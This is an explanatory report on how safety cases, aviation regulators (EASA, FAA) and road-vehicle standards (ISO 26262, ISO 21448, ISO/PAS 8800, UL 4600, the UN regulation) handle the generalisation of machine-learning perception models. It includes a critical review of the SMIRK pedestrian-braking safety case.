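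In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a method, developed at the University of York, for building such a case for a trained model. AMLAS has six stages. Each produces evidence and part of the argument, and engineers return to earlier stages when they find a problem. Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK and published all 34 documents, data sets and other items it calls for.

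In the first stage, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the model has to meet. They take account of other components and of people who could catch its errors. The acceptable level of risk has to come from outside AMLAS, and the argument assumes that engineers have assigned the requirements correctly. SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its developers made the perception software responsible for preventing both missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

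The second stage turns these responsibilities into measurable requirements. SMIRK has to detect pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%, miss no more than 7% of those within 50 m and locate each one to within 50 cm. It also has to work for pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements separately, compared their findings at a meeting and later checked the corrections.

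None of these numbers is derived from a tolerable rate of harm. The 93% is an example from the AMLAS guidance, and the developers adapted the other limits from earlier research. They say that a feasibility study and system tests confirmed the 93% for SMIRK. The study and tests can show that the figure is achievable and that the car brakes in the chosen scenarios, but not how many missed pedestrians per 100,000 hours the requirements would allow. SMIRK's safety case therefore lacks the first link of the chain described above.

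The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements under these headings. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and no labelled box may be more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Automated checks test for problems such as images that are too dark.

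To check that their data was balanced, the developers compared it with Swedish accident statistics. People under 20 are involved in 27% of pedestrian accidents but only 12% of fatal ones. The developers roughly matched the share in fatal accidents, so children make up 12.5% of the data, and they raised the share of women for fairness. Matching the share in all accidents would have more than doubled the proportion of children. Either basis is reasonable, but the two give different average miss rates for the same model.

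In the fourth stage, engineers train the model, record their decisions and run internal tests. SMIRK's detector produced false positives in 0.42% of internal test images within 80 m, over four times the limit. Most were cones and spheres mistaken for people. The developers had planned for this by adding the check for unfamiliar images described earlier, which reduced the rate to 0.012%.

### What SMIRK's verification found

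The fifth stage is independent verification on data that played no part in development. These are SMIRK's results, with and without the check for unfamiliar images:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
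| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages are calculated over all images or sequences in range. Nearly 4% of the images contain no pedestrian, so 96.1% is close to the highest possible score.

With the check switched on, SMIRK fails the written requirement for five-frame sequences, which allows only 1% to fail. Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3% failure rate with a limit of 3% instead, without explaining the difference, and conclude that SMIRK met every requirement.

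The check removed most false positives but also rejected real people, raising the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. In the published counts, 92% of the additional misses were of one figure, the construction worker. The verification set has about 30,700 images of each figure in that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of the worker's images. This is above the 7% limit, although the average over all three figures is well below it. The developers considered children the hardest group and checked separately that SMIRK met its limits for them, but they did no separate check for the worker.

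All three pedestrian figures used for verification were new to SMIRK, but the check rarely rejected the child or the businesswoman at this distance, so it may have rejected the worker more often because of their clothing. The check was meant to stop the car braking for traffic cones, but it may also have made the car less likely to brake for road workers.

The sixth stage tests the model inside the complete system. In the simulator, SMIRK never braked for a cone, cube or other plain shape. The developers also log known errors. For example, the check for unfamiliar images is unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

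Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. This helps with cones, but for pedestrians it removes the benefit of seeing them several times. If the check wrongly rejected 3% of frames independently, it would lose

1 − 0.97³ = 8.7%

of pedestrians within three frames. Under the rule in the earlier example, where one detection in three frames was enough, the same error rate would lose only 0.0027%. The effect of an error rate per image therefore depends on how the rest of the system combines the images.

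The system tests could easily have missed this problem. Four of the 25 scenarios used the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four and in their slightly altered repeats. If it had an 8% chance of failing in each run, it would still pass eight independent runs about half the time.

### Where the argument can fail

An assurance case compares the data with the written ODD, so a condition missing from the ODD can also be missing from the data requirements and the tests. SMIRK's developers took their list of pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue, which has no girls and no female road workers, so the data could meet the requirement to include every type of pedestrian in the ODD without including either group. The developers also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and say that more detailed signatures might have changed the results.

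There is no complete list of the situations a perception system can meet on real roads. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want the system to do and the requirements engineers can write down, and consider a complete set of requirements very hard to produce for an open environment. But other methods of assurance have the same problem, and a written operational design domain (ODD) at least gives reviewers something specific to criticise. Developers can also start with a small ODD, as SMIRK's did, and extend it as they collect evidence.

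Confidence in the data is partly a matter of judgement. AMLAS calls for a justification that the data requirements are sufficient, which will typically rely on expert review and statistical analysis. The labels can also depend on how experts settle disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing them until they agreed. The same model had 30% fewer errors when measured against the second set of labels.

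Small doubts also add up when an argument needs every data requirement to hold. If there are 20 requirements and reviewers are 99% sure of each, independently of the others, they should be only about 82% sure that all 20 hold.

One response is to calculate confidence instead of asking reviewers for it. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) does this for an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates how far the nose wheel is from the line, and a statistical model estimates the uncertainty of the network's error. Engineers can use this to calculate the probability that the aircraft stays within its permitted distance of the line, and include it in the assurance case. But a distribution shift can make both the network and the calculated probability wrong, so people still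 have to judge whether the data are representative.

A third weakness is that developers usually write the argument themselves, knowing the conclusion they need. They choose how to divide up the claims, which groups to examine separately and which limits to apply. The definition AMLAS uses requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but an argument can be compelling without being valid. SMIRK's safety case is orderly and contains a great deal of evidence, yet it reports success on a requirement that, as written, the system failed.

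Defenders can reply that a structured argument makes such mistakes easier to find because it links each claim to its evidence. Borg and colleagues gave the verification to engineers who had not built the model, submitted the safety case to peer review, and published the data and code. Readers can find the mismatch between 1% and 3%, and the missed detections of the construction worker, by comparing their tables.

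This reply is convincing for SMIRK, but it depends on reviewers having access to the evidence and time to check it. Peer review did not remove the mismatch. Openness was also difficult. SMIRK will never run in a real car, yet its industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of what each had contributed. A company selling a real braking system has stronger reasons to keep its evidence private, and if it does, only the regulator or a hired assessor can look for such mistakes.

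## How do aviation regulators ask for proof of generalisation?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, and its approach to machine learning centres on "learning assurance". In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, this means planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model has to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and provide "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". EASA gives no figure for "sufficient". Applicants have to define and document acceptable levels for their own system.

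EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, gives the details. It is non-binding guidance, but EASA can apply it to individual projects, and by 2025 it had done so for several manufacturers' applications. Conventional aviation development follows a V shape, in which engineers work down from requirements to detailed design and then back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and verifying it, and calls the result the W-shaped process.

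The guidance excludes the most dangerous uses. Aviation engineers rank items by the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only in items below levels A and B. This rules out a camera system that could by itself crash an airliner, however well it generalises. The taxiing aid described earlier, which alerts crews to No Entry signs, could qualify because a faulty alert is a minor failure. The model's parameters must also stay fixed in service.

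### Are the data complete and representative?

Under objective DM-07, applicants verify their data. EASA calls assessing the data's completeness and representativeness a prerequisite for ensuring performance on unseen data and calculating generalisation bounds.

To assess completeness, an applicant can divide the ODD into cells and count the data points in each. A developer of a runway detector might use ten ranges of distance, five approach angles, six times of day and four levels of visibility, which makes 1,200 cells. EASA lets the applicant choose the size of the cells and the number of images in each. It says the assessment needs several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

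Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, note that EASA requires coverage of the whole ODD but does not specify how to demonstrate it. They propose a procedure and apply it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide the relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. These four variables alone give about 6.1 million combinations. Engineers can then remove combinations that are physically impossible or harmless. For example, two aircraft that are far apart in altitude a few seconds before closest approach will not collide. The procedure reduced the space to be verified by about 60%.

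Stefani and colleagues count the ODD as covered when every remaining cell contains at least one tested scenario. This coverage is useful for finding gaps but is weak evidence of performance. If a model passes one test in a cell, its failure rate there could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as a precondition for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

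Data are representative if conditions appear in them about as often as they will in operation. For a simple quantity such as altitude or image brightness, an applicant can use a standard statistical test to compare the data with the distribution expected in operation. EASA warns that this may not be enough for images, because nobody can list all the possible backgrounds. For example, two image collections could match in brightness and time of day even though one shows only runways surrounded by fields.

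EASA therefore also describes a discriminator, a function that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. Testing whether the function gives high probabilities to data sets from that distribution and low ones to others requires no labels, but it does require examples of both kinds. A discriminator that correctly gives low probabilities to data sets with unfamiliar snow or darkness may still give a high one to a data set with an unfamiliar type of runway lighting. EASA also advises applicants to set their requirements for a technique before choosing one, so that they cannot pick a technique because it gives their data a favourable result.

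### Natural frequencies or enough rare cases?

EASA asks for the training, validation and test sets each to be both representative and complete. An applicant who improves one property often makes the other worse, because a complete data set needs many examples of cases that are rare in operation, and a representative one therefore contains few of them.

Suppose a developer collects 20,000 independent images of runway approaches at their natural frequencies, and 100 of them (0.5%) show snow. The model gets 10% of the snow images and 1% of the others wrong, so its overall error is 1.045%. With only 100 images, the margin of error for snow is about 14 percentage points either way. The developer adds 4,900 snow images, which narrows the margin to about 2 points. But snow now makes up a fifth of the test set, so the measured overall error rises to 2.8%, more than two and a half times the true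 figure.

If a test set over-represents snow, importance weighting can correct the result, provided the developer knows how often snow occurs. Over-representation is harder to avoid in training, where a model may need many snow images to learn what a snowy runway looks like. Kaindl and Kramer warned that adding hand-picked images can invalidate a bound calculated from the training data.

EASA's advice shows how easily the aims of completeness and representativeness conflict. One method it describes for checking completeness is to plot the data in two or three dimensions, where the points should fill the plot evenly. If they form a dense cluster, the developer may need to thin it out. But a representative data set should have clusters for conditions that are common in operation.

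*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), the report of a research project for EASA, calls this a necessary trade-off, because developers must amplify rare cases for a model to learn them properly. It recommends that developers analyse the ODD to decide how far to favour one property over the other, then document and justify their choice. This lets the regulator see the decision but gives no rule for judging whether it was right.

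### Independent test data and a bound on the gap

Objective DM-06 requires separate training, validation and test sets. EASA expects stricter independence for more critical applications. The test images should ideally be real, with synthetic ones added for situations such as flight at the aircraft's limits. Engineers run the trained model on the test set, then repeat the test after converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

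Applicants must then provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" under objective LM-04. EASA concedes that large networks often cannot meet this requirement from training data, for the reason the earlier VC calculation showed. It does not rule out that sharper bounds will become usable, but until then it points applicants to a large test set.

This interim route is mathematically sound, but it requires a large test set. As with driving data, a cautious applicant would measure the set's size in runway approaches rather than single images. A margin of one percentage point requires 18,400 approaches, which an aircraft making eight a day would need more than six years to record.

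The sample is even smaller if the applicant claims that the model works on runways that were not in its training data. The test images in the earlier runway-monitoring experiment showed only 79 runways. If those were a random sample, the margin for a claim about runways in general would be about 15 percentage points either way.

### Stability, robustness and the check on the bound

Three further objectives concern how much the model or its outputs change when something else does:

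| Objective | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | The training run | Different starting parameters, replaced data points, wrong labels |
| LM-12 | Ordinary inputs in operation | Sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Adverse or abnormal inputs | Snow, fog, out-of-distribution images, images designed to fool the model |

LM-11 addresses underspecification. An applicant has to choose the comparison carefully, because the training of the 50 ImageNet networks described earlier would have looked stable on standard test scores alone.

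For LM-12, the applicant has to cover the whole ODD, including unusual combinations of conditions. For LM-13, some test inputs should also be out-of-distribution or designed to make the model fail. EASA considers formal methods promising here. These are mathematical proofs, for example that a model's answer stays the same if no pixel in a given image changes by more than a set amount. At present the proofs are only local, so proving this for each of 10,000 images covers small changes to those images but not a picture of another runway. Galibert and colleagues also found that most of the stability and robustness properties that engineers can verify today are local.

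EASA suggests adding any images that fool the model to the training data and retraining the model. This may well improve it, but the applicant then has to repeat the earlier tests.

Under the last of these objectives, LM-14, the applicant uses the test data to check the bound promised under LM-04. Suppose a model gets 1% of its training images wrong, and the applicant claims that the generalisation gap is below two percentage points. The error in operation should then be below 3%. If the model gets 2.6% of 20,000 independent test images wrong, this doesn't confirm the claim, because the margin of error is about one point and the true error could be 3.6%. Confirming it with 95% confidence would require a measured error of no more than about 2%.

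The check also cannot detect a problem that the training and test data share. EASA lists several of these among the data errors applicants should look for, including collecting data from a single source and using a different camera in service than in development. If the developer recorded all the images with one camera and the aircraft uses another, the model can pass LM-14 and still perform badly in service.

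### What the trials on aviation tasks found

EASA developed much of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera-based systems for aircraft. Their first joint study, in 2020, used a system that guides an aircraft to a runway by camera. The discriminator and EASA's concession about bounds for large networks both come from that study.

The second study, EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), examined a system that detects other aircraft. Its safety assessment covers out-of-distribution inputs, the conventional tracking software that processes the network's detections, and ways to validate the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. In a passage quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), *CoDANN II* describes the link between requirements and implementation as statistical instead of deterministic. An applicant therefore has to show how often the model meets a requirement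 and that the rest of the system can handle the cases where it does not.

The MLEAP project tested EASA's objectives more broadly. Over two years, Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis applied existing methods to three tasks:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions in several accents, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong
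- finding dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- reproducing the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones, called ACAS Xu

Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools they tried could isolate even a few of these factors. Most measure something else, such as how similar two samples are, and experts have to interpret the results. The methods for tables and images gave useful information, but those for speech did not.

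The project obtained precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, which gave the researchers some confidence that behaviour on the test data would persist, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. Some measures that researchers have proposed as signs of good generalisation even had better values for models that generalised worse. Most modern vision models are deep networks, so the project did not close the gap that EASA had acknowledged.

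Galibert and colleagues recommend combining bounds with other evidence, including statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and an analysis of individual errors. They also question what a target such as 95% accuracy means without knowing how the errors in the other 5% are distributed. For example, it matters whether an inspection system misses shallow dents spread over many aircraft or every lightning strike near a fuel tank.

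The project found EASA's requirements on stability and robustness applicable. For completeness, representativeness and the generalisation of deep networks, it mainly found that each applicant will have to argue its own case. These are the contractors' findings, and EASA has not adopted them as official positions. They are still the most direct evidence of how workable EASA's objectives are, because the team tried to meet those objectives on real aviation tasks.

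### Rules still in draft

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that the public had three months to comment, and that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. The draft keeps the concept paper's limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA says it will initially restrict how critical an AI system can be and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

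EASA is also revising the concept paper. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 and asked for comments by 12 August. EASA (2026) says that the new version adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a September aviation conference, so Issue 02 was the latest final version at that time.

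*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective on generalisation bounds in two. An applicant would provide a bound in advance and later verify the finished model's ability to generalise. This is clearer than the current wording because it separates a prediction from a measurement.

The division could also create a problem for developers of large perception networks. A sufficiently large test set may satisfy the second objective, but Christensen and colleagues say that theoretical bounds are still too loose to satisfy the first. Developers can calculate in advance how precisely a test set of a given size will measure a model's performance, but that guarantee would hold equally for a very bad model. EASA will have to say whether it accepts such a guarantee as a bound. If it does not, large networks will have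 no practical way to meet the first objective.

EASA also intends to draw on an industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing it, with regulators taking part. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the date of the first release, but by June 2026 the target had slipped to December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. The first release will cover only items at levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for A and B. EASA's main worry is that the standard may not be ready in time to support its rules.

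### The American case-by-case route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. It applies its existing certification process except where that process clearly falls short. When an applicant proposes something new, the FAA and the applicant negotiate an issue paper, which records the evidence the FAA will accept for that product.

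The American company Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that takes much more computing power. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could meet the regulations. The network still had to meet the normal requirements for level D.

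The case shows that an applicant can get a means of compliance for a neural network agreed under existing American rules. But it is a weak precedent for perception because the network imitates an algorithm. Engineers can in principle generate as many new test cases as they like and run the algorithm to find the right answers, all with little effort. For each new test, a developer of a runway detector has to fly or simulate another approach and then label the images. EASA recognises this difference in its guidance, where it allows developers of models that imitate a high-fidelity model to test them entirely on data from that model.

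The FAA has also told industry that the properties it cares about in a trained model include its expected prediction error, the level of confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Expected error and confidence correspond closely to the quantities in a generalisation bound. The FAA disagrees with EASA's approach mainly because it is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished product.

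A test of the finished model can reveal a failure that no review of the development process would find, such as an error introduced when engineers converted the model for the aircraft's computer. But the test result means little if the developer has repeatedly tuned the model on the test data, and the regulator can only discover that from records of the process.

Both regulators accept the same standard for conventional airborne software, and Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that both will accept ED-324 for machine learning. Until then, they warn, applicants may have to duplicate their certification work, which could make some products too expensive to develop.

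### Checking every possible input

A developer can avoid the statistical problem altogether if the model has few enough possible inputs to check them all. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. Each takes a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and returns an advisory such as "strong left" or "do not climb". An optimisation method has already calculated the right advisory for every point on a grid of these numbers. The researchers then built what they call a Safety Net:

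1. They trained neural networks on the entire table of situations and correct advisories.
2. They ran the networks on every entry in the table.
3. They stored the correct advisory for each entry that a network got wrong.
4. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks it up among the stored corrections. If it finds no correction, it uses the network's answer.

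For vertical advisories, each of nine networks covers 4,053,465 grid points. The networks gave the correct answer at 97.8% of these points on average, and stored corrections fix the remaining errors. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point, so its generalisation gap over the grid is exactly zero. A worse network would need more corrections, but the system would be just as accurate. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective of verifying generalisation on the finished model.

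The guarantee covers the points on the grid but not the real situations between them. The 65 values of relative altitude are 250 feet apart on average, and the system treats an aircraft between two values as if it were at one of them, whereas the original method interpolates. The grid also covers a smaller range of speeds and distances than a certified system would need. The researchers estimate that a full version of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states in each of its parts, which is still few enough for a computer to work through.

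The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their 223 MiB vertical system with a table of at least 4 GiB for the real collision-avoidance system, which covers far more situations. A plain list with one byte for the correct advisory at each of their own grid points would take only about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues expect better encoding to reduce their system to about 20 MiB.

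The researchers say their task is compression, not generalisation. They used the same data for training, validation and testing, and trained the networks to memorise it. This is acceptable because they have checked every grid point the system encounters.

It is impossible to check every possible image. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. A colour frame from SMIRK, the simulated braking system, has 360,960 pixels with about 16.8 million possible colours each, so the number of possible frames has about 2.6 million digits.

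Nearly all of those frames would be meaningless noise, so a developer would want to check only the realistic ones. But nobody can list the realistic frames, for the same reason that nobody can list all possible backgrounds. Somebody would also have to label each frame, because there is no table of correct answers. A developer can still divide a runway detector's ODD into 1,200 cells and test the detector in every one. Each cell would contain far more possible images than anyone could check, so the claim about untested images would still depend on statistics.

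## How do road-vehicle standards ask for it?

Car makers have no equivalent of EASA's objectives on generalisation bounds. They follow several standards, most of them voluntary, each written by an expert committee to address a different cause of harm. Governments decide separately what a manufacturer must show before it can sell a car.

### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011, covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. The malfunction may be a random hardware fault, such as a memory error that alters one of a model's parameters, or a systematic fault, such as a programming mistake that crops the camera image. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it, and the rating determines how strict the development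 process has to be. A committee has been working on a new edition since 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles* (2024).

A perception model can miss a pedestrian without any such fault. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, including models that fail to generalise. Suppose low sun dazzles a camera and the model fails to detect someone crossing. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition and the model's weakness in glare is a functional insufficiency.

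According to Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, engineers use ISO 26262 to check whether they have implemented the specified functionality correctly, and ISO 21448 to check whether that functionality is safe enough.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. If glare is a known hazard, the developer can stage tests in glare and measure how often the car fails. The developer can then improve the model, add a sensor or exclude glare from the operational design domain (ODD), until the remaining risk is acceptable.

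Unknown hazards are harder to address because developers must first find them, through long road tests, randomised simulation and data from cars already in use. Engineers can then work on them as known hazards.

The benefit of such a search depends on how many kinds of hazard there are. Suppose a car meets an unknown hazardous scenario once every 10,000 miles on average. The developer drives 300,000 miles, meets about 30 and fixes every kind it finds.

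If there are ten equally common kinds, each turns up once per 100,000 miles on average. The chance that a given kind never appears during the test is e⁻³, or about 5%, so fixing the kinds that do appear removes about 95% of the danger. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, each turns up once per 10 million miles, and the chance that a given kind never appears is e⁻⁰·⁰³, or about 97%. The developer then fixes about 30 kinds, which removes only 3% of the danger.

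The developer can tell these cases apart by counting repeats. The share of encounters whose kind has been seen only once estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. This Good–Turing estimate would be about 5% with ten kinds and 97% with 1,000. It depends on how engineers define a kind, since a person in a costume and a person carrying a mirror could count as one kind or two.

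*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria. Developers must therefore state a number, such as a maximum collision rate, but they choose and justify it themselves.

### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO extended both standards to machine learning with ISO/PAS 8800. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO 26262 still covers hardware faults and ordinary programming mistakes. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that this includes mistakes in a conventional program that prepares data for a model, even if the program is part of the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 21448 to address gaps in what the model has learned.

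ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. According to its introduction, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast.

Outsiders cannot easily check how far those principles go, because ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page document and the free preview stops after the contents list and introduction. The preview omits the text of the clauses that matter most for generalisation: 8.6 on quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, 9.5.5 on metrics and thresholds, Clause 14 on measures during operation, and Annex D on safety-related properties. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards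 body BSI, is the most detailed free account. Hawkins is also the lead author of the AMLAS guidance that SMIRK's developers followed.

According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 treats a lack of generalisation or robustness as a weakness that developers have to manage, and its recommended remedies include redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists safety-related properties among the inputs from which developers derive AI safety requirements, along with the safety requirements of the wider system, the definition of the input space and any insufficiencies found in use.

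Annex D is "informative", which means it is guidance and not a condition of conformity. The annex sections on out-of-distribution data and distribution shift in an August 2024 draft are also informative. None of the mandatory requirements that Hawkins lists mentions a generalisation bound. EASA makes generalisation an objective in its own right, whereas a car maker has to turn it into a requirement for each model.

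### From a stop sign to a data set

Hawkins's example is a model that detects stop signs for an automated car. It shows how developers are meant to connect each requirement to the one above it:

| Level | Requirement in the example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Perception, per frame | Detect stop signs within 80 m in 95% of frames, and place them within 1.2 m |
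| Trained model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across the listed weather, light and sign damage |
| Data | Images of every viable combination of those conditions |

Mean average precision is a standard score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Two detectors can both score 0.90 even if one misses more signs and the other reports more signs that aren't there. Hawkins therefore requires developers to justify that a score of 0.90 satisfies all the higher-level requirements.

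The example gives no figure for the permitted misses per 1,000 miles, so nobody can check whether 95% of frames is strict enough. As with SMIRK, nothing links tolerable harm to the model's threshold. One requirement is also ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means the model must be right in more than 99% of such frames. At ten frames a second, a model that barely met this limit could report a false stop sign every ten seconds.

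The data requirement is the most demanding. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, giving up to 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. If these were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30 images, fewer than one for each kind of sign. Hawkins uses synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images in heavy rain, so the claim depends partly on how realistic the synthetic ones are.

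The images were also taken on German roads with a different camera, although the car is intended for the United Kingdom. The example's developers confirm that the cameras are comparable and remove signs that British roads do not have. The remaining images still lack signs found in Britain but not Germany, and they still show roads where traffic keeps to the right. This kind of distribution shift has caused trouble elsewhere. Hawkins offers the example as a simplified single pass through the process, so it should not count as a real safety case, but it shows how easily a developer can meet a written data requirement without removing the shift.

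### Verification and use on the road

ISO/PAS 8800 requires evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements and confidence that it has no unintended functionality. The second requirement could cover shortcuts, such as a network that recognises the hospital where an image was taken instead of the disease. Each test needs a pass/fail criterion.

Developers derive the tests partly with methods from ISO 26262. One divides inputs into classes whose members the software should treat alike, so that testing a few members covers the rest. This works for a program that applies one rule to every speed between 30 and 50 km/h. It is much weaker for a neural network, which may detect a sign in one foggy image and miss it in another that looks the same to a person.

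In Hawkins's example, people who did not develop the model create the verification images, adding extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers. The aim is to show that the model detects stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on a scale of simulated disturbance. To support the comparison with drivers, developers would need to know how far a driver could see in haze of 0.5, and how well people detect the signs in the same images.

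A more useful result of such a test is a limit on operating conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the engineers of the wider system when the model meets its requirements in only part of its input space. Those engineers can bar the car from driving itself in thicker fog, or add a sensor that works in it.

The requirements continue after release. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes runtime monitoring as part of the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle. The contents list of Clause 14 includes collecting field data, re-evaluating the assurance argument periodically, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the model.

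ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800. It marked the document for revision in February 2026, and by March it had abandoned a first plan to split it into parts. On 7 October it registered two new projects, this time for full international standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI or its use, and leaves the details for methods such as machine learning to later parts. Any more specific requirement on how perception models generalise will therefore probably come after these two.

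### UL 4600 and the gaps in a safety case

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its principal author is the safety researcher Phil Koopman. The standard requires developers to write a safety case and have independent assessors review it, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles.

UL 4600 is mainly a long list of topics and known pitfalls. For each topic, the safety case must either contain an argument or explain why the topic does not apply. Developers have to consider what their training data leave out, how the vehicle will behave when it meets something nobody anticipated, and how they will find out that this has happened. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* adds that the standard explicitly covers inputs designed to fool a network.

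A list like this can reveal an omission that testing against the ODD would not. SMIRK's simulator had no female road workers, so the ODD, data and tests all left them out. A reviewer who has to ask which groups of people the data omit might notice this.

UL 4600 also relies on safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose one claim is that a car detects 99.9% of pedestrians before they are within 40 m. If fleet data show that one pedestrian in 200 is detected later than that, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer then has to correct the vehicle or the argument. The indicator works only if another sensor or a later frame reveals the late detection.

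### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted for the first global regulations on automated driving systems. They cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain (ODD) and exclude driver assistance. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules in two votes, under two treaties with different members.

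The 1958 treaty provides for mutual recognition, so a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. More than half of its 62 members voted, all in favour. The 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the 1998 treaty's version takes effect only through each country's own rule-making.

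Neither vote brought the rules into force immediately. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 treaty of the regulation on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, six months later unless more than a fifth of the 62 members object, which would take 13 objections. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported an expected delay of about a month.

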